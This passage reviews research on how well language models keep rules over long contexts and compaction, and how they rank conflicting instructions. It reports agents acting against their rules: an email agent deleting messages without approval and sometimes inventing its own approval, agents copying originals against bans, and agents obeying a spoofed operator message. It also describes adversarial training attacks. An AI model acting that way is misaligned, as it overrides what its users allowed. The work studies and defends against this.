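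Scores look better when researchers count each rule separately. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 prescribed keywords, a test they call IFScale. When given 500 keywords, the best model included about 340 of them (68%). That figure is probably out of date. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, describes a 2026 repeat of the test and claims a roughly tenfold improvement.

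This progress is compatible with the collapse in VeyraBench. A rule to include a keyword is one of the easier kinds, and even GPT-4o followed such a rule 98% of the time when it was the only one. Eliav also tested small and mid-priced models rather than flagships.

Realistic prompts for agents tend to have fewer but more complicated rules. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each, and models rarely follow the longest of them perfectly. The paper recommends splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions. Eliav gives similar advice for prompts with more than about 40 rules, but lists testing it as future work.

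### Layout and position of the rules

Eliav cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. Newer models seem less sensitive, at least to common layouts. VeyraBench presented the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and the share of rules each model followed differed by at most about five points between markdown and plain text.

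Gemini Flash was much more sensitive to the other layouts. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. None of the other four models showed anything similar, so an average over all five would hide the problem.

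The position of the rules mattered about as much as their layout. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules kept by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and had no clear effect on Sonnet. A developer can't predict the direction without testing the model. The test contained no conflicting instructions, where position can also affect which instruction takes priority. If the shop's refund limit were moved to the user's message, it would lose the higher priority that the system prompt is supposed to give it.

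These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of paraphrasing, because Eliav changed the presentation of the rules and kept their content the same. A developer still has to find out by trial whether "never promise a refund above $50" works better than "refunds are limited to $50".

### Imitation of earlier replies

In a conversation, the context fills up with the model's own replies, which affect what it does next. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with VerIFY, a set of 28 simple instructions such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. The researchers assembled conversations of up to 50 turns from trivia questions or everyday dialogue. Each ended with a test question that was either harmless or tempted the model to break the instruction. For example, one instruction bans the word "green" because it is a password,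 and the tempting question asks for the color of grass.

The researchers controlled the assistant's earlier replies. In one version of each conversation every reply followed the rule, in another every reply broke it, and in a third the researchers left the replies unchanged. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. All four models complied most often after replies that had followed the rule. Replies that had broken it sharply lowered compliance, and the earlier replies had a larger effect in longer conversations.

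Including the instruction hardly affected the two smaller models. If every earlier reply had begun with "Hello", their next reply usually did too, even without the instruction. The larger models depended more on the instruction. Every model did best when each user message repeated the rule and each earlier reply had followed it.

This supports the Bayesian part of the mixture argument, in which earlier text is evidence about how the assistant behaves. It also means that one breach can lead to others. Once the shop's assistant has promised a customer $120, that promise stays in the context and makes another generous promise in the same conversation more likely.

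The experiment is limited because the models are several generations old, the rules were in user messages rather than system prompts, and even the 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens. The short conversations make the results more worrying, however, since compliance fell while the context was still far smaller than a modern window.

### Six ways to restore a broken rule

Robinette and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. They took conversations in which the earlier replies kept the rule, inserted one reply that broke it five turns before the test question, and applied a remedy after each breach they detected. Their six remedies were:

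- **Reminder.** The next user message repeats the rule, at a cost of about 30 tokens.
- **Explanation.** The next message explains what was wrong with the reply and repeats the rule, which takes about 50 tokens.
- **Rewriting.** A language model corrects the reply, and the corrected version replaces the original in the history.
- **Combination.** The next message contains an explanation, a corrected reply and the rule, about 80 tokens in all.
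- **Summary.** A language model summarises the whole conversation, and the context restarts with the summary, followed by the rule and the next question.
- **Guided attention.** The model computes attention over the instruction and over the remaining text separately, then adds the two results with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

Guided attention changes the model's computation, so developers who use a model through a commercial service can't apply it. It directly addresses the dilution argument by keeping the instruction's share of attention at 60%, however long the conversation is. The table shows average compliance over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

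| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Reminder | 63.3% | 77.6% |
| Explanation | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Rewriting | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Combination | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Summary | 61.0% | 79.4% |
| Guided attention | 41.0% | 83.1% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is a relative increase, from 46.4% to 83.1%, or about 37 percentage points. On the smaller model, guided attention reduced compliance, mainly because the model often avoided answering the question. The combination also backfired on that model. Its corrections repeated the banned words, and compliance with the security and alignment rules, many of which ban words, fell from 61% to 44% in ten-turn conversations.

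Without a remedy, Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style rules was 84% after 10 turns, 9% after 25 and 2% after 50. Rewriting removed the detected breaches from the history, so the model should have had mostly good examples to imitate, but compliance was still only 25% after 25 turns and 21% after 50. Repeating the rule raised those figures to 90% and 88%. For this model and these rules, the main problem was that the instruction was too far back or had too much text after it, rather than that the model imitated earlier breaches. By the mixture argument alone, a longer run of compliant replies should have strengthened the rule.

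All six remedies were easy to trigger in the experiment because code can detect a missing bullet point or a banned word. A shop that wanted to remind its assistant after every excessive promise would first need a reliable way to detect such promises.

### Newer models over fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on rules from real conversations, such as a demand for snarky answers or a ban on pronouns. It discarded rules that models tend to follow without being asked, so the remaining rules go against the models' habits. Adherence would probably decline less for a rule that matched those habits. Simulated users, each with a profession and interests, asked 50 questions in a row, and each model wrote all its own replies.

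A language model judged whether each reply followed the rules. When tested on answers written to follow or break a rule, it caught almost all the violations but mistook about one in nine compliant answers for a violation. These false alarms lower the scores at every turn, so they don't by themselves explain a decline over the conversation.

With a single rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth. With three rules given at the start it fell by 38%, and with three rules added one at a time it fell by 63%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% respectively. Some of the 63% drop occurred because the models began with one rule to follow and ended with three. But even when three rules were active in both cases, the models did worse if the rules had been added one at a time.

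In another condition, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, after forty turns of conversation. A large amount of earlier text evidently didn't prevent the models from following a new rule, so something that happened after a rule was introduced weakened it.

After each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start. Imitation could explain this, since most of the replies in the context followed a rule that no longer applied, but Canaverde and colleagues did not test this.

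Truncation could also have caused some of the decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which would have removed a rule given in the first turn. Truncation can't explain the decline in the condition that mixed additions and replacements at random, because every active rule there came from the last 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27%.

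### Finding facts in long documents

Early research on long contexts mostly tested retrieval, the ability to find a fact in a text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models of the time retrieved facts well from the beginning or end of a long input but badly from the middle. Current models have largely overcome this at moderate lengths. For VeyraBench, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked five models about facts 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through. With up to about 64,000 tokens of text, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every layout.

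Beyond that, the results depend on the model. At the 512,000-token level, Gemini Flash answered at least 93% correctly in every layout, while Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 67% to 87%. Claude Haiku had difficulty at the 128,000-token level, where it answered 82–87% correctly with three of the layouts but only 38% with plain text. Plain text was the shortest version, at about 94,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for the table. Both contained the same facts, so the number of tokens can't by itself explain the difference.

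A model that retrieves information accurately may still fail to follow a rule. Eliav's questions named the relevant star system or guild, which gave the model a cue for finding the answer. A customer who complains about a cracked kettle doesn't mention the refund limit, so the model has to apply the rule without such a cue. This may be one reason compliance can decline within a few thousand tokens while retrieval stays accurate over tens of thousands, though no experiment here measured both on the same models.

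Longer documents can also make models more likely to invent answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, gave open models sets of generated documents and included questions about people and things that weren't in them. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up answers to 1.2% of these questions. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model exceeded 10% at 200,000. Fewer models were tested at each longer length (35, then 26, then 11), so these figures don't all describe the same group, but individual models also got worse. GLM 4.5's accuracy over all questions fell from 97% at 32,000 tokens to 87% at 128,000.

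Eliav, by contrast, found no invented answers in 5,760 questions about missing facts. The two studies used mostly different models and different questions, and Eliav usually asked for a missing detail about something that did appear in the text. Refusals may also have hidden part of the problem. On questions containing a false claim that the model should have corrected, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at the shortest length to 90% at the 128,000-token level. A model that refuses to answer can't invent an answer, and a refusal counts as correct on questions about missing facts.

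### Many dependent steps

Even if an agent follows a rule equally reliably at every step, it is more likely to break the rule at least once as the number of steps grows. For example, an agent may be told to ask before deleting anything throughout a session. If it obeys at 99% of opportunities, independently each time, it will complete 50 opportunities without a breach in 60.5% of sessions. The calculation is the same for 50 rules in one response. A rise in the number of sessions with a breach therefore does not prove that the instruction is losing its effect, which would require a fall in the rate of compliance per opportunity.

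In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) applied the same reasoning to correct answers rather than obedience. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability rᴴ. Mittal gave nine models four artificial tasks, and the formula fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the task most like real agent work, the model had to follow a chain of links, using a tool to open each one before it could see the next. Seven models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen.

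Mittal then tried to find out whether the number of steps or the length of the context was responsible. For the other three tasks, which included keeping account balances up to date, the models received the same operations in three ways:

- One operation arrived per turn, and the full history stayed in the context. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36%.
- The operations arrived in the same number of turns, but the software kept only recent history and a carried-over state. The cut was about 50%.
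- All operations arrived in a single message. The cut was about 33%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the version with the full history.

The evidence does not fully support Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps, rather than length, drives the decline. Shortening the context did make the decline steeper, so a shorter context is not always better. But it also removed the agent's record of its earlier work, and that loss may have outweighed any benefit of the shorter text. In the other two versions, the text grew along with the number of steps. The study has no version that adds irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps the same, which would be needed to measure the effect of length.

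The numbers also have problems. Mittal uses the formula and a mean r of 0.61 to project a success rate of 42% for eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The value of r was not constant either, since accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old. The paper still provides good evidence that errors accumulate in long tasks and a useful warning about cutting an agent's history.

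### Telling the causes apart

Distance from the rule, the amount of text, imitation of earlier replies and the number of steps usually increase together. An experiment can separate their effects only by changing one and holding the others constant.

| Possible cause | Test that isolates it | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the rule | Move the rule nearer to the question without changing the remaining text | Robinette and colleagues: repeating the rule restored compliance where correcting earlier replies did not |
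| Total amount of text | Add neutral text before the rule, so that its distance from the question stays the same | Canaverde and colleagues: a new rule worked about as well at turn 41 as at turn 1 |
| Imitation | Keep the conversation the same but swap replies that keep the rule for replies that break it | Robinette and colleagues: compliance fell sharply in all four models |
| Dependent steps | Change how many steps depend on one another, with the same amount of text | Mittal: decline with more steps, but text grew too |

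The evidence is strongest for imitation, because Robinette and colleagues manipulated it directly, although only on older models. The evidence for distance is harder to interpret, because a reminder moves the rule closer to the question but also adds a second copy, and either change could help. The evidence for the total amount of text differs by task. Forty turns of conversation did little to reduce compliance with a newly introduced rule, whereas hundreds of thousands of tokens reduced some models' ability to find facts.

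A developer could test all four causes on a single rule, such as the refund limit. The experiment would cross two positions of the rule (at the start or just before the last message) with two lengths of harmless delivery records, two kinds of earlier reply and two numbers of dependent order lookups. That makes 16 versions of the conversation. With 100 runs of each version, each setting of a factor would have 800 runs. If compliance is around 90%, the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 1.5 percentage points, so the experiment could usually detect an average effect of four or five points. The interaction between position and length would be especially informative. If extra records lower compliance only when the rule is at the start, the problem is the text between the rule and the question, and a late reminder should help. If they lower it equally in both positions,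 a reminder would help less, and the developer would have to cut the records.

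## Experiments on shortening a full context

A model can fail to follow a rule that is still in its context, but in a long session the rule may drop out of the context. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the provider rejects a request that is too long for the context window, and the session stalls. Software therefore shortens the context before it reaches that limit.

### Truncation, selective removal and summaries

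Truncation drops whole messages according to their position. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a setting in OpenAI's Assistants API that keeps only the most recent messages. This takes almost no computation, but it drops the oldest rules first.

Selective removal deletes material by type. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears older tool results, such as file contents, once a conversation passes a threshold. The agent can often fetch these again, and the user's instructions stay in place. But a rule that reached the agent through a tool result would be deleted too.

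Most current agents rely mainly on compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI use only this method. Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode also trim tool output. Cursor, another coding tool, summarises as well.

### One compaction step

Suppose the shop's assistant has spent an afternoon on a disputed order, and the customer told it early on not to cancel anything without asking her. After each reply, the software compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold. Docker's default threshold is 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the same default for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Some thresholds are a fixed number of tokens instead. LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, a guide to using that agent with other companies' models, gives a default of 150,000,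 which is only 15% of a million-token window.

Once the context passes the threshold, the software sends the history to a model with a standard prompt for a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduce two such prompts in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In Anthropic's default prompt, the stated purpose of the summary is to provide continuity, and the instruction is to "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." There is no mention of rules. The other prompt comes from Pi, the software behind an agent called OpenClaw, and has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

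The summary then replaces the history. Inspect keeps system messages and the original input unchanged, and if the shop's software does the same with its system prompt, the $50 refund limit stays in the context. But the assistant will know about the customer's request only if the summary includes it.

At the next trigger, the model summarises the earlier summary together with the newer text. Agents usually keep the full record in storage, but going back to it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. A rule left out of one summary is therefore normally missing from all later ones.

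Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, tested four open models and found that when the input grew 48-fold, to about 98,000 tokens, the average summary only tripled, to about 3,000 tokens. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. Ten runs on the same input produced summaries that differed in length and content, and the differences tended to increase with longer inputs.

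The summariser has to decide what to keep before the next request arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a message that one person must send before hearing the question. They put 15,000 items into a context and told Anthropic's compaction service that every later question would be whether some item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses, and a Bloom filter (a compact data structure for such lists) of the same size had a much lower error rate. Lack of room is a less convincing explanation when a summary omits a single rule, which takes far less space than 15,000 items. More likely, the rule was left out because it had no bearing on the work in progress.

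### Violations after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the consequences with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each run begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work then fills the context, and a user asks for something that would break the rule. Code checks the agent's tool call, for instance the recipient's address. Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. The table shows how often the agents took the prohibited action in three of those conditions.

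| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen argues from the DeepSeek row that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only 16 violations in 27 runs after compaction against 10 in 27 with no rule. Over all seven models combined, violations were less common after compaction than with no rule, presumably because some of the summaries kept the rule.

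A language model judged whether the rule had survived in the shortened contexts from five of the models. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where it survived, and broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it did not. This difference could also arise if summaries tend to omit rules in the tasks where agents are most likely to misbehave, so Chen tested the rule's effect by editing a summary directly. GLM-5.1 violated the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never did when the rule was restored to the same summary.

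GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Chen takes this as ruling out context length as the cause, but it does so only for short contexts. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues' model often ignored a rule even though the full rule was still in the context.

### The summariser and the agent

One model can write the summary and another can act on it, so Chen tried every pairing of three models on the five tasks with company-specific rules. Each figure is the violation rate over 15 runs.

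| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main test evidently came from its summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules about as often as Claude did with its own. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted on them, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The summariser matters more, but the agent's caution still makes a difference when the rule is missing.

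Developers who let a cheaper model write the summaries, as Docker's software allows, would therefore need to test whether that model's summaries keep the rules, even if the agent itself follows rules well.

### Which rules are most at risk

Five of the nine tasks used company rules that no model could guess, and the other four used rules that safety training already covers, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the safety rules. Violations of a $100 limit on purchases, the closest match to the shop's refund limit, rose by 43 points. When a safety rule drops out of the context, a model can still follow it from training, but training doesn't cover what a particular shop allows.

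The location of the rule mattered just as much. Chen gave three models the same company rules in different places and then compacted the context:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message that the software preserves | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

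The zero results from how the software works, because the summariser can't omit a message that is never sent for summarising. In the shop, this protects the refund limit but not the customer's request about cancellations or a returns policy that the assistant looked up during the conversation.

Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for summaries in the same test. Keeping the oldest turn as well led to none. However, ConstraintRot states its rule at the start, so this method would not have protected a rule given in the middle of a session. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Chen also found that someone who controls material the agent reads can make the loss of a rule more likely.

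The size of these effects depends on how short the summary must be. Chen set a tight word limit to force a choice about what to keep. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the rule's survival rate from 23% to 88% and cut violations from 28% to 7%. This suggests that the headline figure of 30% reflects unusually short summaries. But 300 words is generous for a context of a few thousand tokens. The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested compressed text much more, reducing 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860.

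### An agent with a mailbox

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce a February 2026 incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool that deleted emails without further checks. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on but never approved a deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 summaries with five different phrases, for 100 sessions in total.

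No session had a deletion before compaction, but 30 had at least one afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and two of those had deletions. Of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out, 28 (37%) had deletions, almost the same as Chen's 38% for missing rules.

The before-and-after comparison lacks a control because no session continued past the same point with its history intact. Some agents might have deleted emails anyway. A better test started from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the user's next message. Agents then deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30.

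The missing instruction explains much of the problem, but restoring it was not enough. In some of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same reply. The summaries may have contributed, because one of them had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicts with an instruction to wait.

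### Rules in longer sessions

For a larger test called CONPACT, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "never include my name" or "use metric units", and added them one at a time to the first message of long sessions from chats, work with tools and online research. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction, but the rate varied widely. Two methods that don't write summaries kept almost nothing, four combinations of open model and prompt kept about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had sessions of 220,000 tokens, kept about 50%.

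GPT-5.4-mini's results also varied greatly with the prompt and the type of session. With the Pi prompt, which has a section for constraints, the model kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats. The chats may be an unfair test, because the researchers made them long enough by joining well over a hundred separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date.

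The researchers extended Anthropic's prompt with a sentence telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. In the chat sessions, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

Rules given later in a session were much more likely to survive compaction. In sessions with tools, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Halving the session to 50,000 tokens raised the figure for the first message to 59%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary at the end of the session. Compacting earlier might therefore save more rules each time, but it would also mean compacting more often, and they didn't test the combined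 effect.

The rules in CONPACT are artificial, so the researchers also collected 126 rules that people had written in bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, together with records of coding agents working on those requests and reports. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules, but the effect on behavior was smaller. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, the model chose the compliant one 80–86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93–98% when the rule was placed after the summary. It chose the compliant answer 80% of the time even with a method that kept fewer than 1% of the rules, evidently because many of them describe what a model would do anyway.

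### Task scores stay high while rules disappear

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a serious loss of information often doesn't lead to worse work. They ran newer and larger models in OpenCode on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from its executable file, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 were similarly stable. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the paper task at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

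Later summaries also omitted more of the rules. The program task has three: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted 0.92 of these on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though OpenCode's prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". The increase is partly due to a change in which models were averaged. Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules but compacted rarely, so the later summaries came mostly from the GPT models.

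Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the tasks, in which the goal never changes and the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading the files that contain its work. Those files don't record instructions such as a ban on using the internet. If a summary left out the ban, the loss wouldn't show up in a benchmark that scores only the finished program.

This is evidence that rules are lost in compaction, but not that their loss caused the cheating, because the agents that broke the rules in these runs had started before the first compaction. An agent that was already copying the original may also have had little reason to restate the ban in its summary.

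To study instructions given during a session, the researchers extracted 269 constraints from users' messages in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The customer's request about cancellations belongs to the last group.

### Why the estimates differ

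The three studies, all preprints, give very different figures for how many rules survive.

| Study | Rules and summariser | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Company and safety rules, five models, tight word limit | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Test rules, open models, 100,000 tokens | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Test rules, GPT-5.4-mini, 220,000 tokens | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules from GitHub, six methods | 1–29% |
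| Salle and colleagues | Program task, GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
| Salle and colleagues | Program task, GPT-5.4 | 41% |
| Salle and colleagues | Program task, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions in Claude Code | 81% |

Chen's figure includes runs with deliberate attacks, which probably lowers it. The real coding sessions look better partly because more than a third of their constraints described what to build, and summaries nearly always keep such descriptions. Even so, the riskiest kinds of instruction survived there more than 60% of the time, well above the rates for open models in CONPACT. The choice of summariser seems to matter most, since results on the program task range from 9% to 83% with the same prompt and rules. But those percentages average over all summaries in a run, which puts models that compact often at a disadvantage.

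These figures do not show that compaction loses a fixed share of rules. Better models have not necessarily solved the problem, because losing one rule in six per summary is still serious for an agent that deletes files or sends emails.

### Re-inserting the rules

The most direct remedy is to exclude the rules from summarisation. Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, stores them separately and reinserts them word for word after each compaction, using about 47 tokens each time. In the main test, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of a set of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context.

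Wang and colleagues found that a rule placed right after the summary can work better than the same rule in an uncompacted session. With the full 100,000 tokens and the rule in the first message, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 59–71% of the time, when about half would be expected without any rule. With the summary followed by the rule, it did so at least 93% of the time. A rule near the end of a shorter context is apparently easier to follow than one at the beginning of a long context. Compaction could therefore improve compliance if the software puts the rules back.

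Pinning works only for rules that the software can identify and quote. A developer can mark the refund limit in advance, but not a request that a customer makes during the conversation. Wang and colleagues address this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. After compaction, the software appends the list to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the test rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

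Those results probably overstate how well the extractor would do with real customers. By default, each test rule began by stating that it applied for the rest of the session, which is what the extractor looks for. When it is unclear whether an instruction should last, the extractor leaves it out. It did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails. It missed 12% of these, and they are the rules whose loss can do the most damage. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent had looked up in a document. Since the procedure only adds to the list, if a customer later told the shop's assistant to go ahead and cancel, the assistant would have two contradictory instructions.

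An agent can break a rule even after the rule is restored to its context. The mailbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the instruction, whereas pinning reduced violations to zero in ConstraintRot. This may be because the mailbox agent could take hundreds of steps, while an agent in ConstraintRot makes one decision about one request.

Pinning a rule also doesn't settle who may change it. When Chen added a recent message, purportedly from the operator, that withdrew the pinned rule, agents broke the rule in 17% of runs, even though it was still in their context. Adding a note that only the operator could change the rule reduced this to 10%.

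## Tests with conflicting instructions

Whether a later message can override a rule depends on how the model ranks their sources, and AI companies now deliberately train this ranking. Researchers test it by giving a model two conflicting instructions and recording which one it follows.

### How the hierarchy became a training target

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They proposed giving instructions different levels of privilege, as real operating systems do with programs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how they wrote artificial conflicts across three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on them, using example responses and then reinforcement learning,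 which rewards a model for good responses.

OpenAI's Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy more exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that role i allows, counting down from the highest role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the shop's customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the set shrinks to Spanish replies that promise no more than $50. If she demands a promise of $120, no response satisfies both her and the developer, so her demand has no effect. If she made both requests in one message, the formula, taken literally, would also discard the request for Spanish, but the researchers' explanation makes clear that only the conflicting instruction should be discarded.

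Each training task in IH-Challenge has a high-priority instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, a blank space for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the response. During training, a second language model writes a message for the blank space, tests whether the current version of the trained model resists it, and revises it. This repeats until the second model stops or runs out of attempts. The trained model then answers the final message several times and earns a reward for each answer that passes the check. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because the trained model it tests them on keeps improving.

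The researchers kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect a wrong choice between instructions rather than a lack of skill. They used programs as graders because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language-model grader. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the developer has declared public. Leaving these out raised average robustness to conflicts slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but made the model less useful, as its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

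With the full training set, GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conversations where the user contradicted the developer, its score rose from 83% to 95%, but it stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message. In ordinary chat, the training modestly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

The kinds of conflict in the training data also matter. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or a similar NVIDIA dataset, so they generated 9,544. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap the upper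 and lower case of the system message. The correct response is to put the user's message inside tags without following it.

The researchers measured performance under conflict as a share of performance on the same task without conflict. Training on these puzzles raised that measure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, on benchmarks with quite different conflicts. The training transferred much more broadly than when Edelman and colleagues trained a model to resist imitated user content. In a few cases the measure exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive caution and recommend adding examples without conflicts.

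### One email as data and as an instruction

A ranking of roles doesn't determine which parts of a message are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, gives the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the question is data, and the assistant should report it. If the user asks the assistant to respond to new emails, the question becomes a request for the release date, which the system prompt forbids the assistant to share.

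The assistant has to work out what the sender is asking for, because answering the email would break the rule. This is true even if the email counts as data in both cases and only the user gives an instruction. Permanently labeling everything from the inbox as "data" would not determine whether the assistant should reply or what it should say.

Some tests measure whether a model separates instructions from data, a property that Zverev and colleagues formalised in 2024. They put an instruction inside text that the model is supposed to process and check whether the model treats it as part of the text. These tests work well when the task is fixed, as in translation, where the correct response to an embedded command is to translate it. They are harder to design for an assistant that handles correspondence, because acting on some requests in the mail is part of its job.

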